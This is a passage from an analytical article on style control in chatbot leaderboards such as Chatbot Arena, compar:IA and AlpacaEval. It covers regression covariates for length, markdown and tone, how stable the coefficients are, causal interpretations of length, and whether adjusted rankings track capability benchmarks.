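| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, and controlling for markdown alone raised it by eight. GPT-4o-mini fell two places with length control alone and five with markdown control alone. These shifts are compatible with the coefficients because a coefficient measures how much one standard deviation of a feature affects a single vote, while the effect on a chatbot's score also depends on how far its style differs from its opponents'. A chatbot that writes responses of average length with almost no markdown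 will gain little from length control and more from markdown control.

The markdown-only ranking overstates markdown's effect because its coefficients also capture some of the effect of length, which is why Claude 3 Opus falls from eighth to tenth when length is added to the regression. Even so, adding markdown to a regression that already includes length raises Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to tenth and lowers GPT-4o-mini from eighth to eleventh. When scores are close together, a change of a few points can move a model several places.

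Some changes were larger on the Arena's "hard prompts", a category of more demanding requests. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first. LMSYS's table shows Llama 3.1 405B gaining one place on hard prompts and none in the overall ranking, although LMSYS names it among the chatbots that "rise substantially".

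Li and colleagues caution that their data are observational, so something they did not measure could make an answer both longer and better. They had planned randomized trials of length and markdown to address this.

### Adding tone and emojis

By early 2025, many new chatbots wrote in a more excitable tone and used more emojis, but the four original covariates measured neither. The Arena's team, by then called LMArena, tested both in April 2025 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which adds the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression.

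Tone is harder to measure than emoji use because it requires judgment, so LMArena used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. LMArena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, and to choose exactly one label. The next table shows the resulting coefficients, with and without length and markdown in the regression.

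| Covariate | With length and markdown | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The largest tone coefficient, for a negative tone, is worth about 7 points, while length in the same regression has a coefficient of 0.238, worth about 41 points. Friendly answers do somewhat better than neutral ones, but part of their advantage comes from length and formatting, since the gap between very positive and neutral answers shrinks by almost 40% when the regression includes those variables. Only the gaps between tones are informative, because every answer has exactly one of the five tone labels and adding the same amount to all five coefficients would cancel out of every comparison. The same is true of the chatbots' strengths.

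Emojis have almost no effect of their own, but the tone labels may already account for their effect, because a classifier is likely to treat a string of emojis as a sign of enthusiasm. LMArena's example of a very positive answer, about James Dean's dog, is full of emojis.

The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 98 rating points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't account for which chatbot wrote each answer. If newer chatbots are both better and more cheerful, some of the wins by cheerful answers are due to the chatbots' ability, and the regression can attribute those wins to ability rather than tone.

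Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer one that plays along. Tone can therefore be part of what the user asked for, and correcting for it in those conversations removes some of the substance.

LMArena's example of an answer with a negative tone is also incorrect. It starts by telling the user that a detail in a riddle was unnecessary, then concludes that a girl called Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A vote against this answer could be a reaction to the tone or to the error.

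### The Llama 4 Maverick case

LMArena published the tone study soon after a dispute over a chatbot that its developer had tuned to please voters. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had competed on the Arena. In a statement on 8 April, LMArena criticized Meta for not making it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contested votes with their answers, added the publicly available version to the site, and tightened its rules for developers.

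When LMArena controlled for length, markdown, tone and emojis together, the experimental version and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which has a more restrained style, rose. The tone coefficients were small, so length and markdown probably accounted for most of the experimental version's fall, unless its tone was very unusual.

The experimental version did well without style correction. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the documentation for the Arena's ranking software, includes a plain Bradley–Terry fit to votes released in July 2025. The experimental version ranks ninth in that fit with 1,067 points, 57 behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

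Style control can reduce the reward for tuning a chatbot to voters' tastes, but only where the tuning changes something the covariates measure. A developer can optimize for votes without knowing which features voters like, so training can produce an appealing tone or turn of phrase that no covariate measures. The regression will then attribute its effect to the chatbot's strength.

### Present practice

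Style control began as an optional view and later became the default. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, from about spring 2025, lists the plain rank before the style-controlled rank, with Grok-3 first on the plain ranking and third on the style-controlled one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, does not date the switch. However, its 26 August 2025 entry says that the leaderboard for chatbots that search the web would, as an exception, default to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style affected votes differently there. The general default must therefore have changed between the spring and late August.

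The project, since renamed again to Arena, ran ten leaderboards when it released its full ranking history in 2026. Arena lists style-controlled versions of four: text, vision (questions about images), search, and documents that users upload. The leaderboards for code, images and video have no such version. A generated video has no headers or bullet points, so a style correction for video would need different covariates.

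LMArena doesn't appear to have added tone or emojis to its standard correction, although it said in April 2025 that it would soon extend sentiment control to every category. Its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released with 140,000 conversations that July, lists only token and markdown counts in the style-control data. The changelog records no later addition of tone or emojis.

The rest of the ranking method has changed more. In 2024, Arena was already reweighting votes because some chatbots appear in more contests than others. In July 2025, it improved the weighting by making a match-up count for less the more often it occurs, so that new or retired chatbots with few votes would have a fairer influence on the scores. It also replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals with much less computation. The new weights widened the intervals and produced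 more ties.

In May 2026 the Arena's regression for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards gained two covariates unrelated to style, one for each of two newly found biases. The Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests partway through. In these contests, voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

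The terms for a chatbot's side of the screen and for which company's chatbot came before it are more like home advantage than length is, because the chatbot controls neither. Removing these effects therefore doesn't remove the effect of anything the chatbot did.

### A rival leaderboard's covariates

Other organizations have fitted similar regressions with different covariates. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a leaderboard in September 2025 where people compare answers during ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression with three style covariates, which are the differences between two answers in token count, number of markdown elements, and loading time. The first two are plain differences, whereas the Arena divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values.

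Length was again strongly associated with votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. More surprisingly, slower answers also did better. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern.

The choice of covariates changed the ranking considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, ranked first without controls and fourth when length was controlled for. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, a mode in which the chatbot reasons at length before answering, fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, but only to third with all three covariates. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when markdown was controlled for, but was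 ninth again with all three covariates.

A user waiting for an answer could reasonably count speed as part of a chatbot's quality. But once the regression includes loading time, the ranking compares chatbots as if both answers arrived at the same time. Li and colleagues concede a similar point about their own covariates, writing that what counts as a confounder (an outside factor that distorts a comparison) is partly a matter of interpretation.

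### The Arena's regression and AlpacaEval's

Both regressions add style to a Bradley–Terry model and then remove the style terms, and both treat two chatbots symmetrically. They differ in most other respects:

| | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model | Visitors to the site |
| Opponent | One fixed baseline | Many other chatbots |
| Prompts | The same 805 for every chatbot | Whatever visitors type |
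| Style covariates | Length | Length, headers, bold, lists |
| Measure of length | tanh of the scaled difference | Standardized relative difference |
| Length coefficient | A separate one for each chatbot | One for all chatbots |
| Difficulty of the prompt | Included | Not included |
| Result | Predicted win rate at equal length | Strength in Elo-style points |
| Effect of a new chatbot | Other scores stay the same | The whole ranking is refitted |

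The most important difference is how the length coefficient is estimated. AlpacaEval uses 805 verdicts on a single chatbot, which works poorly when nearly all of that chatbot's answers are longer than the baseline's. The Arena uses votes on every chatbot, so it can correct for a consistently long-winded one based on the effect of length in other contests, even if that chatbot's own answers vary too little in length to show the effect.

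A shared coefficient is also harder to manipulate. The truncation trick that works on AlpacaEval would barely change the Arena's coefficient, because the shortened answers would appear in only a small share of the votes used to estimate it. A chatbot that used the trick would get the same adjustment for short answers as any other chatbot and would still lose most of its matchups.

The drawback is that Chatbot Arena assumes length affects votes equally for every chatbot. It subtracts the same amount for each standard deviation of extra length, even if voters enjoy one chatbot's long explanations and skim another's.

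AlpacaEval and the Arena also handle prompt difficulty differently. Every chatbot on AlpacaEval answers the same instructions, so the regression can estimate how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Most Arena prompts have too few votes for that, so the Arena relies on both chatbots in a contest answering the same prompt. This removes any difficulty that affects them equally, but one chatbot may still be especially good at prompts that call for long answers.

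The second version of Arena-Hard combines an AI judge like AlpacaEval's with a length adjustment like the Arena's. The French government's compar:IA uses the same kind of regression as the Arena, also on human votes.

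## How stable the style coefficients are, and whether adjusted rankings track capability better

The Arena's published style coefficients come from its own voters and a short list of covariates. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines how much such coefficients depend on the other variables in the regression. It uses 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, from compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, where Zilinskas works. The main analyses cover the 116 chatbots with at least 100 contests each.

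Users of compar:IA can vote partway through a conversation and then continue, and did so in 11.2% of these cases. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore rebuilt each answer as it stood at the vote, leaving out later turns and any hidden reasoning. They measured thirteen features: five kinds of formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emojis), length in tokens, and seven properties of the language, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

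Each covariate is the plain difference between the two answers, rescaled by its standard deviation. The Arena uses relative differences, so the sizes of the two arenas' coefficients aren't comparable. In the regression with all thirteen features, the team also capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end to keep a few odd conversations from dominating the result.

The researchers computed the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, resampling the votes and refitting the regression 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates shows how much a coefficient might change with another sample of votes.

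### Four coefficients for bold type

Zilinskas and colleagues report each coefficient as the percentage change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The table shows their figures for bold type under four regressions, along with the equivalent win probability in an otherwise even contest and the equivalent in Elo-style points.

| What the regression includes besides bold | Change in odds | Chance of winning | Points |
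|---|---|---|---|
| A strength for each chatbot | +27.0% | 55.9% | 42 |
| The same, plus the other four formatting features | +19.0% | 54.3% | 30 |
| The same, plus length and language | +11.0% | 52.6% | 18 |
| All thirteen features, but no strengths for the chatbots | +29.1% | 56.4% | 44 |

The fall from 27% to 11% results from collinearity, meaning the covariates rise and fall together. Answers with a lot of bold type usually also have more headers, more lists and greater length. If every answer had one bold passage per list item, the bold and list columns would be identical, and the regression could split the effect between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. The two features overlap less in real answers, so the regression can separate them using contests where they differ in opposite directions, such as when one answer has more bold but fewer lists than the other.

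The coefficient for lists was less stable than the one for bold. It was +16.8% alone, +6.6% with the other formatting features, and +1.7% in the full model, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The coefficient for headers fell from +22.3% to +9.1% and then to +6.8% across the same three models.

In small samples, collinearity produces wide confidence intervals. If two covariates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With more than 100,000 votes the intervals stay narrow anyway, which can make the coefficients look more stable than they are. The interval for bold alongside the other formatting features runs from 16.0% to 22.4%, which excludes both the 27.0% from the first regression and the 11.0% from the third. A bootstrap interval accounts for sampling variation in the votes but not for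 the analyst's choice of covariates.

The full model needs language measurements that are missing for some answers, so part of the change could have come from fitting it to fewer votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by fitting the formatting-only model to the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The estimate for bold was +20.4%, so the smaller sample does not explain the fall to 11.0%.

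Individual coefficients in the full model can also be misleading. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, has the largest coefficient of the thirteen, at −26.3%. Much of this may be a length effect with the sign reversed, rather than a dislike of varied vocabulary among voters, because common words recur and the ratio therefore falls as a text gets longer. Length's own coefficient shrank substantially when the language features entered the regression, and ended at +8.3%.

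We therefore can't safely conclude that French voters care more about bold type than about length, even though the coefficient for bold type is larger. A coefficient is more stable when the new covariates are only weakly correlated with the old ones. For example, the length coefficient barely changed when LMArena added tone and emojis to its regression.

### What the model indicators do

The last row of the table omits the model indicators, which are the columns for the individual chatbots, but keeps all the style features. The coefficient for bold in that row is +29.1%. On the log-odds scale, adding the indicators shrinks the coefficient for bold by 59%, the one for vocabulary variety by 45% (from +32.3% to +16.8%), and the one for average sentence length by almost 90% (from +23.7% to +2.3%).

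Suppose chatbot P uses bold type in nearly every answer, chatbot Q hardly ever does, and P wins 70% of their contests because it makes fewer mistakes. In a regression without model indicators, bold type is the main thing that separates the two, so the regression attributes up to 0.85 in log-odds to it. With the indicators, the regression attributes that advantage to the difference in strength between the two models, and the coefficient for bold type depends on contests in which P omits it or Q uses it.

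Style coefficients can be estimated only if chatbots vary their style between responses. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) shows that if a covariate is a fixed attribute of each contestant, no amount of data can determine its coefficient, because the difference between two contestants' attributes is a linear combination of the contestant indicator columns. The coefficient for bold type can be estimated because the same chatbot formats a recipe and a translation differently.

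Model indicators control only for traits of a chatbot that stay constant across prompts. If P uses more bold on the prompts it understands best, the regression will still attribute some of the effect of that understanding to bold. For this reason, Zilinskas and colleagues don't interpret even the 11.0% as the effect of adding bold type to an otherwise unchanged answer. Analysts can't include the indicators at all when nobody recorded which chatbot wrote each answer.

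The public Arena votes show a similar pattern. Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners in about 98,000 usable votes from LMArena's July 2025 release, using eleven text features but not the chatbots' identities. This style-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.656. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing would give 0.5.

Liu then looked only at contests between chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, a rough substitute for model indicators. The AUC fell to 0.585, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. So most of the apparent effect of length came from stronger chatbots writing longer answers, or at least from something associated with unequal contests.

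Liu goes further and concludes that formatting decides the winner when chatbots are evenly matched. Style did predict those contests better than the chatbots' win rates did (an AUC of 0.585 against 0.53), but the comparison favors style because Liu deliberately chose contests in which win rates would be of little use. That AUC also leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Two chatbots with the same overall record may still write answers of very different quality to a given prompt.

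### Vocabulary, task and conversation length

The most stable language coefficient on compar:IA is for the moving-average type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety that has almost no correlation with total length (0.05). It is the share of distinct words in a 50-token window, averaged as the window slides along the text. An increase of one standard deviation goes with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points, which is more than for bold type or length in the same regression.

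Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether this association depended on how they measured variety. It was still +12.7% with a different measure, +11.7% after they removed common function words such as articles, and +13.3% without capitalized words, a crude way to exclude names. They don't call it a taste for rich language, because technical terms and topic-specific detail also raise the score. The Arena's standard style control has no covariate for vocabulary. It is debatable whether it should, because an answer may use a wider variety of words because it contains more information.

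The association also depends on how long the answers are. Among longer answers, vocabulary variety was associated with +16.5% and extra length with only +6.3%. Among shorter answers, variety was associated with +4.5% and extra length with +44.6%. A single length coefficient averages over both groups and describes neither well.

Averages across tasks hide just as much variation. Code blocks had almost no association with votes overall (+0.8%), but the figure was +13.1% for coding requests and −6.1% for writing tasks. The estimate for bold type was +38.9% for advice, +34.7% for summaries and +26.7% for explanations. For translations, where bold type has little obvious use, it was −11.8%, with an interval that included zero. These figures are exploratory. A keyword list sorted the prompts into tasks, nobody has checked its accuracy on this data, and it labeled about a third of the prompts "other".

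The difference between short and long conversations is larger. In a regression with only formatting features, one standard deviation more bold went with 30.1% higher odds of being preferred when the user had sent one message, but only 7.4% higher odds after two or more. When the regression also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The figure for vocabulary variety differed little, at 16.2% for single-message conversations and 13.7% for longer ones.

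Bold type may help voters find the main points of an answer when they have little else to go on. After several turns, they have also seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and warn against treating the contrast as an effect of longer conversations, because users choose whether to continue. Someone who asks a second question may have a harder problem or may have been dissatisfied with the first answers. The contrast could also come from how the study measures formatting. It adds up formatting over all the turns, so a given number of extra bold passages makes up a smaller part of a long conversation. But the study also adds up length, and the length coefficient fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%.

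### Other voters, and other sources of error

The coefficients seem to hold steady when the list of covariates is fixed and the pool of voters is large. LMArena describes its own as "fairly stable" over time in data up to July 2025. Coefficients are less stable in much smaller arenas.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people to compare the chatbots. They fitted the Arena's four covariates after a first round with 795 usable votes, and again after the agents had retrained their chatbots and a second round had produced 1,096 usable votes.

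| Covariate | First round (95% interval) | Second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

The length coefficient more than doubled and the one for bold type disappeared, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both changes. For lists, the Arena's 2024 coefficient of 0.031 lies below both intervals, so these voters, or these chatbots, do seem to differ from the Arena's.

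Such coefficients can change the main result. In the second round, before style control, NVIDIA's own version of the model was 93 points ahead of the one trained by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. With style control, Astra's was 7 points ahead, which is a statistical tie. About a thousand votes is a small sample for a 100-point adjustment.

The usual intervals leave out some uncertainty, even in large samples. Both the bootstrap and Yan's theory treat every vote as independent, although one person may cast dozens. The compar:IA data contain no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues resampled whole weeks instead of people. The interval for bold hardly changed (8.7% to 13.3%, compared with 8.8% to 13.6%), but this method tests for changes over time and can't isolate the influence of a few frequent voters.

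Some of the Arena's data would allow a better analysis. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used an Arena log that identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address, and followed 24,508 identifiers for at least a month. The risk that a few enthusiasts sway the results also varies between platforms. It is low at Scale AI, where people with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes.

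Chen and colleagues studied whether voters' standards change. They found that between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged chatbots rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of votes with a winner showed no trend, which is reassuring for a regression that uses only those votes, as the compar:IA study does. Huang and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If such votes become more common, this method will tend to pull the estimated strengths and style coefficients towards zero, even if voters' preferences between the answers don't change.

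Yan identifies another error in the style coefficient. When there are many contestants and each pair meets only a few times, errors in the estimated strengths bias the coefficient by an amount comparable to its standard error. The strengths themselves don't have this bias. Yan supplies a correction, and the formula implies that the bias grows, relative to the standard error, with the number of contestants divided by the square root of the number of votes. This ratio is about 1.4 when every pair meets once and 0.3 for compar:IA, so the bias is probably minor there.

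The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong about particular pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the model predicts. They suggest this is because near-copies differ in only a few details, and voters judge them on those. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but using different style covariates can change it a great deal.

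### How far the chatbots move

Controlling for formatting alone barely changes compar:IA's ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between the plain and adjusted versions. But closely matched chatbots still change places, as they do on the Arena. The December 2025 version of Mistral Large, which formats heavily, falls from 3rd to 24th. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rises from 45th to 27th.

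Adding length and language lowers the correlation to 0.931 on the votes with complete data. Of the 116 chatbots, 36 then move at least ten places from their plain rank. GPT-5.3 climbs 43 places, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b drops 48.

The votes provide little basis for choosing between these rankings, even though they can place the same chatbot dozens of positions apart. The formatting-only regression picks the winner correctly in 63.5% of contests, and the full model does so in 64.2%. Accuracy is a coarse measure, and the researchers calculated it on the same votes they used for fitting, so even this small gain may be overstated.

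Ranks are also more fragile than ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003% of the data can change which chatbot comes first on popular leaderboards. The same share of compar:IA's votes would be four. That result concerns the top places, where the leaders may be nearly tied.

An interval for each chatbot's rating doesn't show how certain its rank is. With 116 chatbots there are 6,670 pairs, and if each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, more than 300 could be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a stricter method, which builds intervals for all the differences at once. One chatbot counts as better than another only when the whole interval for their difference is above zero, and each chatbot's rank becomes a range. Zilinskas and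 colleagues found that 87 of the 116 ratings changed by a statistically significant amount under formatting control, but they present the changes in rank as descriptive only.

### Agreement with capability benchmarks

If style control removes a distraction, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated rank correlations between their three rankings and seven sets of capability scores, matching only identical versions of each chatbot. The broadest set is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and is produced by the research organization Epoch AI.

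| Benchmark | Chatbots | Plain ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
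| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowers the correlation in every row, and full control lowers it in all but the last, but none of these differences is statistically decisive. For the Epoch index, formatting control changes the correlation by −0.014 (interval −0.079 to +0.054), and full control changes it by −0.081 (interval −0.199 to +0.005). The agreement between rows is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same chatbots appear in several rows.

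In AlpacaEval, length control raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Because the comparison used the Arena's unadjusted ranking, the increase shows that the AI judge's rankings moved closer to human votes. It doesn't show that they track capability better.

The French data show the same difference between yardsticks. Formatting control raised the correlation between Zilinskas and colleagues' rankings and LMArena's in all four comparisons. It rose from 0.792 to 0.800 against the plain overall ranking, from 0.768 to 0.808 against the style-controlled one, and by 0.017 and 0.072 against the two French-language versions. The intervals for these increases also include zero. Full control lowered all four correlations. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), which describes an automatic ranking of language models, similarly reports better agreement with the Arena's style-controlled rankings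 after controlling for all four of the Arena's covariates. Its yardstick is also a preference ranking, and that ranking already includes the same adjustment.

The capability test is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. An improvement of 0.04, the size of AlpacaEval's, would fall within the interval for the Epoch index. The test is evidence against a large improvement, at least among the 38 chatbots it covers. If the lower figures under full control are not due to chance, they might mean that more capable chatbots tend to write in a more varied way, so adjusting for language removes part of what the benchmarks measure.

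Huang and colleagues' results for ten chatbots are also inconclusive. Progress on twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with the plain human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. After the second round of training, the change in a chatbot's benchmark scores had no clear relationship with the change in its style-controlled rating (−0.19). With only ten chatbots, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size to be distinguishable from chance.

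Style control can still make a leaderboard look more sensible. On 27 July 2026, compar:IA's live site ranked GPT-5.3 47th without style control and 1st with it, while the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. Many observers would find the style-controlled order more believable, but that belief comes partly from other rankings. Neither model has a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the external test can't show whether the biggest changes were improvements.

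Two chatbots on the live site do have entries in the index, and their rankings give less support for the adjustment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the index, and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. The plain ranking placed Flash 5th and Pro 15th. Style control still placed Flash ahead, with Flash 12th and Pro 27th.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the plain and adjusted rankings side by side and state what the adjustment removes. They also propose an experiment that refitting cannot replace, in which an arena randomly varies an answer's formatting while keeping its content the same.

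## What a style coefficient measures when longer answers are also better answers

Adding covariates can change a length coefficient, but it cannot show why longer answers win. Voters may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may contain more of what the user asked for. Removing only the first effect makes a leaderboard fairer, but removing the second as well penalizes chatbots for being thorough.

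### Mediators, confounders and colliders

A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to its effect. If chatbot A writes longer answers than chatbot B and voters favour longer answers, part of A's advantage comes through length. Length is then a mediator between the chatbot and the vote.

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so long answers to such problems would win more often even if voters ignored length. Li and colleagues give this example as something their regression for the Arena might miss.

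A collider is a common effect of two causes, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. Answer length is a collider because it depends on both useful content and padding. Content and padding may be unrelated across all answers, but among answers of exactly 300 words, those with more padding must have less content.

Length is a collider as well as a mediator, which complicates any comparison at equal length. Suppose chatbot P is usually wordy and chatbot Q is usually terse. When their answers are equally long, Q's probably has more content than usual and P's less than usual, so the comparison tends to favour Q. An analyst could correct for this by measuring content, but neither leaderboard does.

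### Two readings of the same regression

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable" mediator. Their length-controlled win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the change in an outcome when the analyst switches a cause while holding a mediator at a chosen value. On AlpacaEval the switch is from the baseline b to the chatbot m, and the chosen value is a length difference d of zero:

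controlled direct effect = win rate of m with d set to 0 − win rate of b with d set to 0

The second win rate is 50% because it compares the baseline with itself. Claude 3 Opus had a length-controlled win rate of 40.4%, so its controlled direct effect is −9.6 points. Its raw win rate was 29.0%, so its total effect is −21.0 points. On this reading, the other 11.4 points of the deficit are due to its shorter answers.

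This interpretation requires that no unmeasured factor influences both the choice of chatbot and the verdict, and that none influences both length and the verdict. The first condition is easy to defend on AlpacaEval because every chatbot answers the same 805 instructions. The second is doubtful because step-by-step reasoning is only one of many things that make an answer both longer and better. The regression includes each instruction's difficulty, but difficulty doesn't measure how thorough a particular answer is.

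Li and colleagues instead call length and markdown confounding variables, and expect the adjusted scores to be "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". But the Arena chooses the two chatbots before either has written anything, so length can't cause both that choice and the vote. The label fits only if ability is correlated with length but doesn't cause it, which isn't true of a chatbot that writes more because it knows more.

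Dubois and colleagues also call length a confounder in places. The calculation is the same either way, but the adjusted ranking estimates which chatbot wins at equal length if length is treated as a mediator, and which chatbot is better if length is treated as a confounder. The second interpretation is valid only if length carries no information about quality.

### Credit for completeness

The main objection to style control is that completeness raises both length and approval. Neither regression measures completeness, so the length coefficient absorbs part of its effect. The rule is the same one that inflated the Arena's list coefficient when length was missing:

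estimated length coefficient ≈ effect of padding + (effect of completeness × completeness per unit of length)

Suppose that one unit of padding adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning, one unit of completeness adds 0.50, and answers one unit longer are on average 0.30 units more complete. The regression then gives a length coefficient of 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.25. These numbers are invented, though the total is close to the Arena's published 0.249. Style control would subtract 0.25, or 43 Elo-style points, from a chatbot whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals', although only 0.10, or 17 points, comes from padding.

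The table applies this adjustment to three invented chatbots. All figures except those for length and completeness are in log-odds, relative to an average rival.

| Chatbot | Extra length | Extra completeness | Raw advantage | Deduction | Adjusted advantage | Due to completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
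| Dense | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The thorough and dense chatbots give equally complete answers, but the adjusted ranking puts the dense one 26 points ahead. The padded chatbot ends up below average even though its content is average. The adjustment subtracts 0.15 too much from both the thorough and padded chatbots, so the gap between them is still correct.

Votes alone aren't enough to determine how the 0.25 divides. It could equally be −0.05 + 0.50 × 0.60, which would mean that voters dislike padding and reward longer answers only for their content. A judge who penalizes wordiness can therefore still produce a positive length coefficient.

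The same ambiguity affects comparisons between arenas. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing answers that draw on the scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. It interprets the lower figure as reduced length bias and more reliable votes. That may be right, but with the invented values above, the coefficient would also fall to 0.14 if completeness rose by 0.08 per unit of length instead of 0.30, with the effect of padding unchanged. SciArena puts every answer into a standard format, which could easily weaken the link between length and content.

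Longer answers aren't better in every respect. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric. This held for both short and long case descriptions. In that setting, a deduction for length may remove credit that the answers didn't deserve.

### What equal length can tell a user

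Defenders of style control can reply that even if a ranking at equal style isn't a ranking of quality, it estimates which chatbot's answer voters would pick if both answers had the same length and formatting. That is useful to an app developer who has room for only 200 words, and to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method did more than lengthen the answers. For these purposes, it is reasonable to rank the dense chatbot above the thorough one.

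The regression predicts the results of contests in which the lengths happen to match, not what would happen if an editor removed only the padding. The padded chatbot gets −0.15 because shorter answers in the data usually contain less content, and the regression applies that pattern to this chatbot too.

Whether length is "undesirable" also depends on the user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the ratings they give. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey of priorities did not include it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. This suggests that the length coefficient partly reflects what particular people want. The French arena's team likewise calls stylistic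 bias "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference" in *compar:IA*.

### Matching the baseline's length

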